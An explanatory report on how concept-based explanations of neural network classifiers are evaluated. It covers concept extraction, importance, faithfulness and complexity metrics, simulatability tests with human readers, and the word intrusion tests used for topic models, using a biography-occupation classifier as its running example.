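# Measuring how well explanations communicate concepts: concept-space metrics and human understanding

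## What a concept-based explanation consists of

A neural network that classifies texts or images computes its answer through long lists of internal numbers, called activations, that a person can't interpret by looking at them. A concept-based explanation explains the network's outputs using a small set of concepts, such as stripes in a photograph or legal vocabulary in a text, that researchers have found in the activations or tested against them. In this report, the task model is the network being explained, and the reader is whoever receives the explanation, usually a person but sometimes a language model used in place of one.

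Attribution, the more common alternative, scores parts of the input and shows the result as a heatmap over a photograph or as highlighted words in a sentence. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) cites several user studies in which attribution fell short. It has been suggested, the paper notes, that this is because a heatmap shows where the important part of an image is but not what the network recognised there. Concepts are meant to show what it recognised.

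Researchers have many ways to check whether a set of concepts matches the network's computation. Checking whether a reader understands those concepts is harder, and fewer studies attempt it. Both checks rely on the same few parts of an explanation.

### Splitting the network

*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a framework for testing concept-based explanations, includes a sample explanation that makes a good running example. The task model in this sample reads a short biography and outputs one of ten occupations: surgeon, photographer, professor, teacher, physician, journalist, attorney, nurse, dentist or psychologist.

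Call the task model f and the biography x. To explain f, a researcher picks one layer and cuts the network there. The part before the cut, h, turns the biography into a list of activations, a = h(x). The part after it, g, turns those activations into an occupation. Together they are the original network:

f(x) = g(h(x))

The cut determines which layer to examine and leaves the network unchanged. Poché and colleagues cut at the penultimate layer, following Fel and colleagues, who found in tests on an image classifier that the last layers were better both for finding concepts and for judging their importance.

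Two more functions connect the activations to concepts. The concept encoder t turns the activations into a list of numbers, u = t(a), with one number per concept. This list can be shorter or longer than the list of activations. A high number means the concept is strongly present in this biography. The concept decoder, t⁻¹, rebuilds the activations from these numbers. The concept directions and the coordinates they give each input make up the concept space.

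Despite the notation, the decoder t⁻¹ usually reconstructs the activations only approximately. A concept-based explanation therefore describes g(t⁻¹(t(h(x)))), the network with its activations replaced by their reconstruction from the concepts. This version can differ from f wherever the reconstruction loses information that g uses.

Concept-based explanation has three components. Concept extraction finds t and t⁻¹. Concept interpretation turns each direction into something a reader can understand. Concept importance measures how much each concept contributes to an output.

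### Concepts chosen by people

In supervised methods, people choose the concepts in advance. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) define each concept with examples in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To test whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras, an analyst collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, then runs both sets through the network up to the chosen layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of activations. The vector at right angles to the boundary between them is the concept activation vector for "striped". Some of their experiments needed only 30 images from a search engine.

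Any set of images yields a vector, even if the images have nothing in common, so a vector may not represent a meaningful concept. To check for this, Kim and colleagues retrain the vector, typically 500 times, against different random photographs, and discard concepts whose scores are not consistent across runs.

A concept activation vector explains an existing network, whereas Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) build the concepts into the network from the start in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their model for knee x-rays first predicts ten clinical features that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and then grades the severity of arthritis from those ten values alone. A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can correct that value and see how the grade changes. The design is still in use. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models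 Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) describes a concept encoder, a predictor that works from the concepts, and the same option to override concept values.

Supervised concepts have names, which can help the reader, but somebody has to label the data, and the list contains only the concepts that person thought of. A name also doesn't guarantee that the network detects what the name describes. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) traced the concepts in such models back to the input and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful there. A reader can understand the words "bone spur" and still be wrong about what the network detects under that name.

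### Concepts found in the activations

Unsupervised methods start from the activations and look for recurring patterns. Fel and colleagues show that the common ones solve versions of a single problem, dictionary learning. Stack the activations of n inputs into a matrix A, one row per input, and look for two smaller matrices whose product comes close to it:

A ≈ UVᵀ

The columns of V are the concept directions, and each row of U holds one input's concept values. The methods differ mainly in what they require of U and V.

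- Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average activation and finds directions at right angles to one another along which the inputs vary most. It can miss a feature that every input shares, such as the dog's head in photographs of dogs.
- Singular value decomposition (SVD) is a close relative that factorises the activations directly, without subtracting the average.
- Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose values are statistically independent of one another.
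- Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative numbers in either matrix, so concepts can only add to one another, like parts of a whole. It works only where the activations themselves are non-negative.
- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to rebuild the activations while keeping most concept values at zero. Its encoder is t and its decoder is t⁻¹, and it can hold more concepts than the layer has activations.

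None of these methods needs labelled concepts, which makes them practical for networks whose concepts nobody knows beforehand. However, each direction they produce is just a list of numbers, with no name until someone interprets it.

### Turning a direction into words

For the occupation classifier, Poché and colleagues extracted 20 concepts with NMF. They then ran individual words through the network and kept, for each concept, the five words that activated it most. Other researchers display whole example sentences or images, or ask a language model to write a label. The sample explanation contains 15 of the 20 concepts, with marks for the occupations that each one supports. Five of them are enough to show the range:

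| Concept | Words displayed | Occupations it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | attorneys, attorney, lawyers, lawyer, counsel | attorney |
| 12 | dentistry, dentist, dental, tooth, teeth | dentist |
| 14 | patel, bangalore, delhi, nagar, india | dentist |
| 13 | resolution, perception, globalization, welcome, impaction | professor |
| 1 | paris, mit, france, vincent | surgeon, physician |

Concept 4 is easy to use. A reader who sees it expects the classifier to label a biography full of legal terms "attorney", and can tell whether the concept is likely to be active in a new biography. Concept 14 is just as readable and more informative, since few people would guess that Indian names and places push this classifier towards "dentist".

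Concept 1 belongs to the same concept space as concept 4, the same encoder produced it, and the classifier's outputs for surgeons and physicians depend on it. But a reader cannot tell from "paris, mit, france, vincent" which biographies will activate it. These words alone do not show whether the direction mixes several unrelated patterns or captures one pattern that isolated words represent poorly and whole sentences would have made clear.

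### How much each concept counts

A concept can be present in the activations without affecting the output. Fel and colleagues give the example of a St Bernard photographed on a lawn. The concept "grass" helps describe the activations, but the network may not need it to recognise the dog. Concept importance distinguishes the concepts that the network uses from those that are only present.

Kim and colleagues measure it by nudging the activations a little way along the concept direction and recording whether the score for the class, say zebra, rises or falls. Their summary for a class is the share of its images for which the score rises. Poché and colleagues use gradient times input, which also takes account of how strongly the concept is present. For concept i and one input with concept values u:

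importance of i = uᵢ × ∂g(t⁻¹(u)) / ∂uᵢ

Here g is the score of one class. The derivative measures how much that score would change if the concept value rose slightly, and multiplying by uᵢ sets the importance of an absent concept to zero.

When g is a single linear layer and the decoder is also linear, the class score is a constant plus one contribution from each concept, and the formula makes each concept's importance equal to its contribution. If the attorney concept has the value 2 for a biography and each unit raises the "attorney" score by 1.5, its importance is 3, the amount it adds to the score. Fel and colleagues prove that, for a cut at this point, gradient times input and a few other methods do as well as any method can on tests that add or delete concepts in order of importance.

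This number is a local importance when it is computed for one biography. A global importance describes a whole class, and Poché and colleagues compute it as the largest local value among the training texts that the classifier assigns to that class. The two can differ. The only concept marked globally for "nurse" is the one with the words "nurses, nurse, nursing, emergency, obstetrics". But for one biography that the classifier labelled "nurse", the sample explanation also includes concept 3, shown as "faith, elizabeth, henry, kelly, london", which globally counts towards "teacher".

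The sample explanation shows readers plus signs instead of raw numbers. It converts each concept's importance into a share of the total, then prints one plus sign for a share between 5% and 30% and two for anything higher, and omits weaker concepts. "Attorney" has a single entry, concept 4, with one plus sign, so the lawyer words account for less than 30% of the total for that class. The remaining 70% or more is spread over concepts too weak to appear, and omitting them is partly why the explanation is short and clear.

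### Faithfulness, complexity and simulatability

Evaluations of unsupervised concepts typically measure faithfulness and complexity, according to *ConSim* (Poché and colleagues). Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the task model computes, for example how closely the decoder rebuilds the activations. Complexity is how much the explanation contains, which researchers usually measure as the number or share of active (nonzero) concepts. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) classes both as internal properties of the explanation.

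Simulatability is how accurately a reader, called the simulator, predicts the task model's outputs after seeing explanations. Predictions are scored against the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. For example, one of the sample biographies mentions a garage mechanic who bought cars cheaply in high school, and the classifier labels it "professor", so a simulator who answers "professor" is scored as correct.

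Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed two such tests for people. One is forward simulation, in which a person receives an input and an explanation and predicts the output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, argued that this test is flawed because many explanations reveal the output. A person told that the lawyer concept drove the output for a biography will answer "attorney" whether or not they understand the model. Hase and Bansal therefore give explanations only with practice examples and test people on new inputs without explanations.

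In counterfactual simulation, a person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation of that output, then reasons about a change to the input. Doshi-Velez and Kim asked what would have to change for the model to give a different output. Hase and Bansal make the change themselves and ask the person to predict the new output, which is easier to run at scale. For example, the sample explanation for the biography of a man interested in dental procedures credits concepts 12 and 14. If the experimenter deletes the phrase about dental procedures, a reader who relies on concept 12 alone would expect the output to change, while one who has understood concept 14 has some reason to expect it to remain "dentist".

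A correct prediction doesn't prove that the explanation helped, since the reader might have guessed it anyway. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) therefore ask for the prediction twice, first without the explanation (the no-explanation baseline) and then with it, and compare the results. Some edits also fall outside what the explanation covers. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) study explanations that language models write about their own answers, and they exclude such edits when they calculate how often readers predict correctly.

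The type of explanation that works best can differ between forward and counterfactual simulation, so a method's good result on one test is weak evidence about the other. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) found that robust explanations, which stay stable when the input changes slightly, worked best for counterfactual simulation. In forward simulation, faithful and sparse explanations did equally well when readers had time, but sparse ones did better under time pressure.

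### Where a score can stop

In *Interpreto*, a software library for explaining language models, Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025) break simulation into two steps. The reader first predicts from the input which concepts will be active, then predicts the output from those concepts. Both steps are easy with concept 4. With concept 1, the reader can do the second step because the importance marks tie the concept to surgeons and physicians, but cannot do the first without knowing when the concept is active.

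A score computed only from the concept space cannot detect this difference. If the words displayed for all 20 concepts were replaced with random dictionary words, the explanation would become useless. But the encoder, decoder and classifier would not change, so reconstruction error, the number of active concepts and every other score computed from them would stay the same. Only a score that tests what a reader can predict would fall.

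Experiments with readers take time and money, which is the main reason so many evaluations stop early. For the same reason, Doshi-Velez and Kim accept formal substitutes for human judgement, but they consider them most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model or explanation being evaluated.

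## Metrics that score the concept space

A concept-space metric is a score computed from the concept space and the task model, without involving a reader. Poché and colleagues computed eleven of them, four for faithfulness and seven for complexity, and found that simulatability tended to rise with faithfulness and fall with complexity. These metrics are easy to run on thousands of inputs, and they detect errors that a reader can't notice. But they can give the same score to a concept space that people can interpret and one they can't.

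### Comparing the network with its reconstruction

Most faithfulness metrics measure what changes when the network runs on activations rebuilt from the concepts. Call this version of the network f_c.

Activation error compares the activations before and after reconstruction:

activation error = average over x of ‖h(x) − t⁻¹(t(h(x)))‖²

Logit error compares the logits, the raw class scores that the network converts into probabilities:

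logit error = average over x of ‖f(x) − f_c(x)‖²

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities themselves. If the original network gives class y the probability p(y) and the reconstructed one gives it p_c(y), then:

KL divergence = average over x of Σ p(y) log(p(y) / p_c(y)), summed over the classes y

Suppose the original network gives a biography an 80% chance of "attorney" and 20% of "professor", and the reconstructed network gives 60% and 40%. Both predict "attorney", but the KL divergence is about 0.09 instead of zero.

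The three scores can give different results for the same reconstruction. If the reconstruction loses something that g does not use, the activation error is high and the logit error is zero. If the reconstruction raises the logits of all ten occupations by 5, the logit error is 250, but the KL divergence is zero because probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

A different approach tests one concept at a time by deleting it. Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, look for the smallest change to the activations that brings the concept's value to zero. For a concept with direction v, the result is:

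a′ = a − (v·a / v·v) v

They then run the rest of the network on a′ and measure how much the output changes. They treat a large change as evidence that the network uses the concept.

### Completeness

An explanation may contain several important concepts and still omit something the network's predictions depend on. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) therefore scores the whole set of concepts by how much of the network's accuracy it can recover.

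They first multiply the activations by each concept direction, set any value below a threshold β to zero, and rescale the resulting list to length one. Call this list v(x). A mapping q then turns it back into activations, which go through g as usual. Completeness compares the accuracy of this route with that of the original network:

completeness = (highest accuracy of g(q(v(x))) over all mappings q − r) / (accuracy of f(x) − r)

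Here r is the accuracy of random guessing, so a useless set of concepts scores 0 and a set that recovers all of the network's accuracy scores 1. Yeh and colleagues cannot search every possible mapping, so they train a small neural network with 500 hidden units to serve as q.

In one experiment, the classifier being explained was about 90% accurate on film reviews. Four concepts had a completeness of 0.97, which means the classifier was about 89% accurate with only those concepts, assuming that guessing is 50% accurate.

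Their argument for scoring the set as a whole uses a simple artificial network. Each of its concepts is present half the time, independently of the others, and the network outputs 1 when an odd number of them are present. Someone who knows all but one of the concepts can only guess the output, so completeness is 0. Adding the last concept raises it to 1. A score that adds up each concept's separate contribution therefore couldn't describe this network properly.

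Yeh and colleagues divide the completeness score among concepts using ConceptSHAP, which averages how much completeness rises when a concept is added to each possible subset of the others. They also checked that the film-review concepts affected the output by adding phrases typical of a concept to the end of reviews. Phrases from one negative concept lowered the average predicted score from 0.516 to 0.103, while phrases from the most positive concept raised it to 0.678.

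Completeness measures accuracy against the true labels, whereas simulatability measures agreement with the task model. If the task model and the version built from concepts are each wrong on 10% of inputs, completeness is 1, but the two can disagree on 20% of inputs if they are wrong on different ones.

### Counting what the explanation contains

The basic complexity metrics are counts. One is k, the number of concepts in the space. Another is the average number of active concepts per input, which researchers call L0:

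L0 = average over x of the number of nonzero values in t(h(x))

Dividing L0 by k gives the share of concepts that are active, which can make a large concept space look simple. If 3 of 20 concepts are active, the share is 15%. If 15 of 500 are active, the share is only 3%, but the reader of an explanation for one input has five times as many concepts to take in.

Poché and colleagues also count the concepts important enough to appear in the explanation, and divide that count by k to get a share.

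Their remaining metrics measure overlap between concepts. Let W be the matrix Vᵀ from the previous section, with one row for each concept direction. The average similarity is:

similarity = (1/k²) Σ cos(Wᵢ, Wⱼ), summed over all pairs i and j

The sum includes each concept's similarity to itself, so 20 concepts at right angles to one another score 0.05, not zero. The last metric is the average covariance between concepts, which measures how much they vary together.

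### Rotating two concepts

In this notation, concept extraction approximates the activations A by the product UW. Let R be any square matrix with an inverse. Then:

(UR)(R⁻¹W) = U(RR⁻¹)W = UW

For any invertible matrix R, the concept values UR and the directions R⁻¹W give the same reconstruction as U and W. The network g receives the same input, so the activation error, logit error and KL divergence don't change. There are infinitely many such matrices, and most of them turn clear concepts into mixtures.

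Take a concept space with two concepts, "law" and "medicine", whose directions have length one and are at right angles. Rotate them as follows:

mixture 1 = 0.6 × law + 0.8 × medicine

mixture 2 = −0.8 × law + 0.6 × medicine

The same formulas apply to the directions and to the concept values. Running four words through the network might give these values:

| Word | Law | Medicine | Mixture 1 | Mixture 2 |
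|---|---|---|---|---|
| attorney | 10 | 0 | 6 | −8 |
| court | 5 | 0 | 3 | −4 |
| surgeon | 0 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| clinic | 0 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Before the rotation, the top words are "attorney, court" for one concept and "surgeon, clinic" for the other. Afterwards, the top words for mixture 1 are "surgeon, attorney, clinic, court". Mixture 2 has medical words at the top and legal words at the bottom. Poché and colleagues display both ends of the list when a concept takes negative values, so mixture 2, like mixture 1, is shown with both medical and legal words.

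The reconstruction is still exact. For "attorney", 6 times the first mixed direction minus 8 times the second gives 3.6 + 6.4 = 10 units of law and 4.8 − 4.8 = 0 units of medicine.

The number of concepts is still two, and the average similarity is still 0.5 because the mixtures are also at right angles. Sparsity changes because each word activated one concept before the rotation and activates two afterwards, which doubles L0 and raises the active share from 50% to 100%. Covariance and the number of important concepts can also change, since both depend on which directions count as separate concepts.

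Sparsity is a limited safeguard, however. PCA, SVD and ICA rarely produce values of exactly zero, so almost every concept is already active and a rotation can hardly raise L0. A higher L0 also doesn't necessarily mean that concepts have become mixed. Splitting "medicine" into "hospital work" and "surgery" would raise L0 for biographies of surgeons, but it might make the explanation clearer.

The extraction method's constraints usually determine which of these equivalent concept spaces is chosen. NMF rules out this rotation because it doesn't allow negative values. Poché and colleagues trained their SAE with a penalty on the total size of its concept values, which the rotation would raise from 10 to 14 for "attorney". PCA selects directions by how much the inputs vary along them, whether or not those directions mean anything to a person.

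### How far the argument holds for completeness

Without a threshold, a rotation couldn't change completeness. The definition allows any mapping q, so a mapping that works for the original concepts also works for the mixtures if it first undoes the rotation. Rescaling to length one makes no difference, because rotation preserves length.

The threshold β complicates this. Yeh and colleagues set it to 0.2 for images of simple shapes, 0.3 for film reviews and 0 for photographs of animals. Even β = 0 turns negative values into zero, so "attorney" goes from (6, −8) to (6, 0), and to (1, 0) after rescaling. The biography of a medical malpractice lawyer, with a value of 10 for both law and medicine, has mixed values of (14, −2), which become (14, 0) and then also (1, 0). The mixtures therefore fail to separate two inputs that the original concepts separate, and completeness can fall if those inputs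 belong to different classes.

Completeness stays the same for the four words in the table. Both legal words become (1, 0) and both medical words become (0.8, 0.6), so a mapping can still separate law from medicine. A rotation therefore affects completeness only when the threshold removes information that the classification needs, and mixed top words don't affect it.

The same reasoning applies to directions with no meaning. Suppose a researcher draws as many independent random directions as the layer has activations, and leaves out the threshold and rescaling. The concept values then determine the activations exactly, so completeness is 1.

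Yeh and colleagues recognised that complete concepts need not be interpretable. They proved that PCA maximises a version of completeness under very strict assumptions, but described PCA's lack of interpretability as a major bottleneck. Their extraction method adds two terms to the training objective. One rewards closeness between each concept and a group of similar image patches or phrases, and the other penalises similarity between concepts.

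They then tested the result on 20 graduate students, using artificial images whose labels depended on five shapes. The students saw ten image patches for each concept and picked the shape the patches shared. On average, they recovered all five shapes with the new method, 3.9 with PCA and 3.75 with k-means clustering. Only eight students tested each method, and they identified concepts but did not have to predict what the network would do.

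### Exchanging the words

Rotation changes the concept space, but an explanation can also fail when the concept space is unchanged. For example, a programming error could swap the words displayed for concepts 1 and 14 in the sample explanation of the occupation classifier.

The reader now wrongly concludes that Indian names and places push the classifier towards "surgeon" and "physician". Random words would make the explanation look broken, but the swapped lists look as reasonable as the correct ones.

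As with random words, all eleven metrics stay the same. Better training data or a more precise measure of reconstruction error would not help, because these metrics do not measure this kind of mistake.

### Why faithfulness needs its own test

The reader cannot detect the exchange either, because someone who sees only the explanation has no access to the activations and cannot check which words belong to which concept. The reader also cannot detect made-up importance marks or a concept that the network never uses. A false explanation may even be easier to read than a true one, since its writer can leave out anything confusing.

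In experiments by Li and colleagues, faithfulness and readability scores correlated at only 0.0 to 0.3 across concepts. A readable concept was not much more likely to be faithful, so neither score can replace the other.

Simulatability tests penalise false explanations because they compare the reader's predictions with the model's outputs. But a low score could mean either that the explanation is false, or that it is true and the reader couldn't understand it. A separate measure of faithfulness helps researchers tell which problem they need to fix.

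Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, argue that earlier measures of faithfulness made explanations of image models look more faithful than they were. To test an explanation, researchers need a surrogate, a function that turns the explanation back into an output they can compare with the network's. Kumar and Ahuja want the surrogate to be as simple as possible because it represents the reasoning a person would have to do to get from the explanation to the prediction. If the surrogate is a neural network, a good score may be due to the surrogate's own computation, which the reader never sees.

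Completeness uses such a network, with about a million trained parameters in their experiment. ICE, an earlier method based on NMF, rebuilds the activations and passes them through the rest of the task model. Neither measure takes the importance values into account, even though readers see them. Kumar and Ahuja propose a simpler measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), which multiplies each concept value by its importance for a class and adds up the results:

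estimated score for class i = Σ αᵢₖ uᵢₖ, summed over the concepts k

Here αᵢₖ is the importance of concept k for class i, and uᵢₖ is the concept's value for the input. SURF compares the estimates with the network's logits and probabilities for every class. Its probability error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated probabilities and the network's, so it is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no overlap.

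To compare the three measures, Kumar and Ahuja used a ResNet-50 image classifier. They built a perfect explanation from the weights of its final layer, then replaced the importance values with random numbers, and finally made the concept directions random as well. A sound measure should get worse with each step. The percentages below show how often the surrogate chose the same class as the network:

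| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| Completeness surrogate | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |
| SURF | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |
| SURF probability error | 0 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

ICE did not detect that the importances were random. The completeness surrogate did badly on the perfect explanation but scored 97.6% on the random one, probably because a trained network can extract the class from whatever information random directions retain. The comparison put completeness at a disadvantage, since Yeh and colleagues designed the measure for concepts that all classes share, and the perfect explanation has a separate direction for each class. Even so, the result on random concepts means that a high completeness score does not show that an explanation is faithful.

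The SURF results also show why agreement on the top class is not enough. With random importances, the surrogate chose the right class 97.5% of the time, but the probability error was 0.862. Activation error, logit error and KL divergence, as defined above, share ICE's weakness because their formulas do not include importance values.

Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven existing methods, with five concepts per class. ICE matched the classifier's top prediction on 98.9% of images but had a probability error of 0.628. An SAE did best, with an error of 0.195. On a separate model that estimates people's ages from photographs, the SAE's surrogate was off by 3.67 years on average. They suggest the errors arise partly because most of the methods find each class's concepts using only images of that class, so the concepts describe images of other classes poorly. Adding concepts did not reliably help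 and made some methods worse.

They also reject deletion tests. Setting a concept to zero may not remove it cleanly, and it can produce activations the network would never encounter in normal use, which make its behaviour unpredictable. SURF avoids this problem but works only at the final layer, where the path from activations to logits is linear. It also doesn't test whether anyone can interpret the concepts, so Kumar and Ahuja recommend reporting it alongside an analysis of interpretability.

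### Scoring meaning without a reader

Some researchers have tried to automate that analysis too. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (June 2026), Klotz, Dantas and colleagues use images that people had already labelled, including bird photographs annotated with attributes such as a striped belly, and everyday scenes annotated with the objects in them. They trained SAEs on the outputs of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, and checked whether individual SAE units matched the labels.

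For each attribute, the method searches for units that are active on images with that attribute and inactive on the others. It scores the match with F1, which is high only when the units are active on most of the relevant images and produce few false positives. Because an SAE may split "striped belly" into one unit for stripes and another for bellies, the method can combine units, up to three in the main experiments, adding a unit only if it improves the match with the labels. The matching score is the average F1 over all attributes.

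A unit can match a label by coincidence, for example by responding to a background that often appears with a certain bird. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to create pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute or object. Their second score, TAPAScore, checks whether the matched units switch on when an attribute appears and off when it disappears:

TAPAScore = average change after adding an attribute − average change after removing one

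Both scores fell clearly when Klotz and colleagues replaced the trained SAEs with an untrained one or with random activations. Three existing metrics did not pass this check consistently, and one of them gave the untrained SAE a higher score than the trained ones. The two new scores sometimes diverged. For one type of SAE trained on bird photographs, the matching score rose as the number of units grew to 2,048, but TAPAScore peaked early and then dropped sharply. Klotz and colleagues conclude that moderately sized SAEs are the most interpretable.

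This approach would detect a rotation that mixes two labelled concepts, because the mixed units would match each label less well. As Klotz and colleagues acknowledge, it depends on the quality of the annotations. Like supervised concept methods, it also misses any pattern that nobody labelled. It doesn't measure whether a unit affects a classifier's decisions, and nobody looks at the images or words that would represent the unit in an explanation. A unit could match the label "striped belly" well while its example images led people to think it meant "small bird".

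Li and colleagues made an earlier attempt that needs no annotations. They assume that a concept is easier to understand when the words that activate it are similar in meaning, an idea they take from research on topic models. Their method collects the words, or parts of words, that activate a concept most strongly, together with the surrounding words that contribute most to the activation. A language model such as BERT represents each word as a list of numbers, e(w), and the method averages the similarity over pairs of words:

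similarity of two words = e(w₁)·e(w₂) / (‖e(w₁)‖ ‖e(w₂)‖)

They calculate a second score from the words that become most likely when the concept is strongly active. The first score describes the inputs that a concept responds to, and the second describes the concept's effect on the output.

To validate the scores, three people rated 200 concepts from a small language model, Pythia-70M, on a scale from 1 to 5. Half of the concepts were single neurons and half came from an SAE. The input score had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the ratings of input readability. A score based on descriptions written by a language model, which takes much more computation, had 0.67. On another measure of correlation, the description-based score was slightly higher, at 0.70 compared with 0.68 for the input score. The output score had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the ratings of output readability. One highly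 rated SAE concept had the words "north, west, east, South", while a poorly rated one had "task, carbohydrates, radiation, musician".

In the law and medicine example, the rotation would probably lower this score, because "surgeon, attorney, clinic, court" is a less coherent list than "surgeon, clinic". Swapping the word lists of two concepts would not change the average, because each list is as coherent as before. Li and colleagues recommend the score as an inexpensive way to filter large numbers of concepts, but say that more rigorous analysis still requires people. Even the human ratings behind the score are limited evidence of understanding, because the three raters judged how readable each concept was and did not use the concepts to predict outputs.

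## Topic models and the word intrusion test

Li and colleagues took the idea for their readability score from research on topic models, where researchers had already found that a good statistical score doesn't guarantee a readable result. A topic model finds recurring themes in a collection of documents without using labels. It treats each document as a mixture of topics, say 70% film and 30% business, and each topic as a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. Thousands of probabilities are too many to read, so people look only at the most probable words. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) gives an example from *New York Times* articles in which one topic starts with "play, film, movie, theater" and another with "sell, sale, store, product".

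A topic model has much the same structure as a concept space. Documents correspond to inputs, topics to concepts, and a document's topic mixture to an input's concept values. NMF, which produced the 20 concepts for the occupation classifier, is also used as a topic model. Researchers usually present a topic by its top words, just as Poché and colleagues present a concept by the words that activate it most.

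### Two tests with intruders

Before 2009, researchers mostly judged topic models by held-out likelihood. They set some documents aside, trained the model on the rest, and calculated how probable the model made the words in the documents it had not seen. For a word w in a document d, this probability is:

p(w | d) = Σ p(w | z) p(z | d), summed over the topics z

A higher likelihood means that the model predicts new text better. But the calculation uses only the topics' combined contribution, so it doesn't measure whether a person could interpret any of them.

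Chang and colleagues designed two tests to find out. In word intrusion, they take the five most probable words of a topic and add an intruder. The intruder is improbable in that topic but probable in another, so people can't pick it out just because it's a rare word. They then shuffle the six words and ask a person which one doesn't belong.

Take the words "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow". Most people pick "apple" straight away because the other five are animals. With "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire", people have to guess. The score for topic k, called model precision, is the share of people who find the intruder:

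MPₖ = (1/S) Σ 1(iₖₛ = ωₖ), summed over the people s

Here S is the number of people, iₖₛ is the word that person s picked, and ωₖ is the real intruder. The expression 1(…) equals 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. If seven people out of eight pick "apple", precision is 0.875. Random guessing would give about 0.17 on average.

One real topic had the top words "committee, legislation, proposal, republican, taxis". Seven of the eight people who saw it picked "taxis" as the intruder, but the model had placed that word in the topic, so precision was at most 0.125.

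In topic intrusion, a person reads the title and first few sentences of a document and sees four topics, each represented by eight words. Three are the topics with the largest shares of the document according to the model. The fourth is an intruder with a low share, and the person has to find it. Chang and colleagues score the answers with topic log odds:

TLO = average over people of log(share of the real intruder / share of the topic picked)

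A person who finds the intruder contributes 0, the best possible result. If the intruder has a share of 0.1% and the person instead picks a topic with a share of 10%, the contribution is log(0.01), or about −4.6. Scores were high for the Wikipedia article "Lindy Hop", which has one clear subject, and low for "Book", which touches on history, science and commerce.

The two tests detect different errors. Word intrusion would detect the rotation that mixed law with medicine, but it would probably miss a swap of two concepts' word lists. Topic intrusion could detect the swap because people would see documents next to the wrong words.

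### Better fit, less readable topics

Chang and colleagues compared three topic models. Probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI) estimates each document's mixture of topics separately. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) assumes that the mixtures come from one common distribution, in which topics are nearly independent. The correlated topic model (CTM) also allows for topics that tend to occur together. They trained each model with 50, 100 or 150 topics on 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. Eight workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, answered each item.

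CTM had the best likelihood in most cases. On Wikipedia with 150 topics, its average log likelihood per word was −7.39, compared with −7.43 for LDA and −7.44 for pLSI. But CTM scored worst on both human tests, while LDA usually scored best on word intrusion. Each model's word intrusion precision also tended to fall as its likelihood rose. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model with more topics divides the text into finer themes, which are less useful to people. On topic intrusion, scores for LDA and pLSI hardly changed with the number of topics, and only CTM's fell as its likelihood rose.

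The trends are weaker evidence than the comparison between models, because each model was tested at only three sizes per collection. Chang and colleagues also point out that an intruder from one topic can seem to belong in another if the two are closely related, so the test may have been harder for CTM. The experiment gives good reason not to use likelihood as a measure of readability, but it doesn't establish that improving the fit makes topics harder to read.

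### The same topics with different words

When people fail to find an intruder, the topic may be incoherent, or its five most probable words may represent it badly. To tell which, a researcher has to keep the topics fixed and change only the words that represent them. *A Poisson convolution model for characterizing topical content with word frequency* (Airoldi and Bischof, 2012) includes such a comparison in a randomised experiment.

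Their concern was that a word such as "year" can be frequent in many topics and distinguish none of them. They therefore also calculate exclusivity, which is the word's rate of use in one topic divided by the sum of its rates across the topics being compared. The FREX score combines frequency and exclusivity:

FREX = 1 / (0.5/E + 0.5/F)

F is the share of words that are no more frequent in the topic than the word being scored, and E is the corresponding share for exclusivity. A word with F = 0.9 and E = 0.3 gets a FREX score of 0.45, which is below the ordinary average of 0.6. The formula pulls the score towards the lower value, so a word needs to do reasonably well on both to appear in the list.

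Airoldi and Bischof fitted LDA to 2,246 documents and made two sets of word lists from the same topics, one ranked by frequency and one by FREX. They made a third set by applying FREX to a model of their own, which estimates how the use of each word varies across topics. For each of four model sizes, from 10 to 100 topics, they gave 400 Mechanical Turk users a word intrusion task with two questions on each kind of list. These were the results with 100 topics:

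| Word lists | Unique words in the five-word lists | People who found the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| LDA, ranked by frequency | 52% | about 40% |
| LDA, ranked by FREX | 97% | about 40% |
| Airoldi and Bischof's model, ranked by FREX | almost 100% | 70–80% |

Only the comparison between the two LDA rows isolates communication, because the topics are the same and the words differ. Ranking by FREX removed nearly all the repetition between lists, but people found the intruder no more often, except in models with few topics. Airoldi and Bischof suspect that LDA estimates exclusivity unreliably for rare words, which then enter the lists whether or not they are informative about the topic. The much better result in the last row can't be attributed to the choice of words, because the topics changed too.

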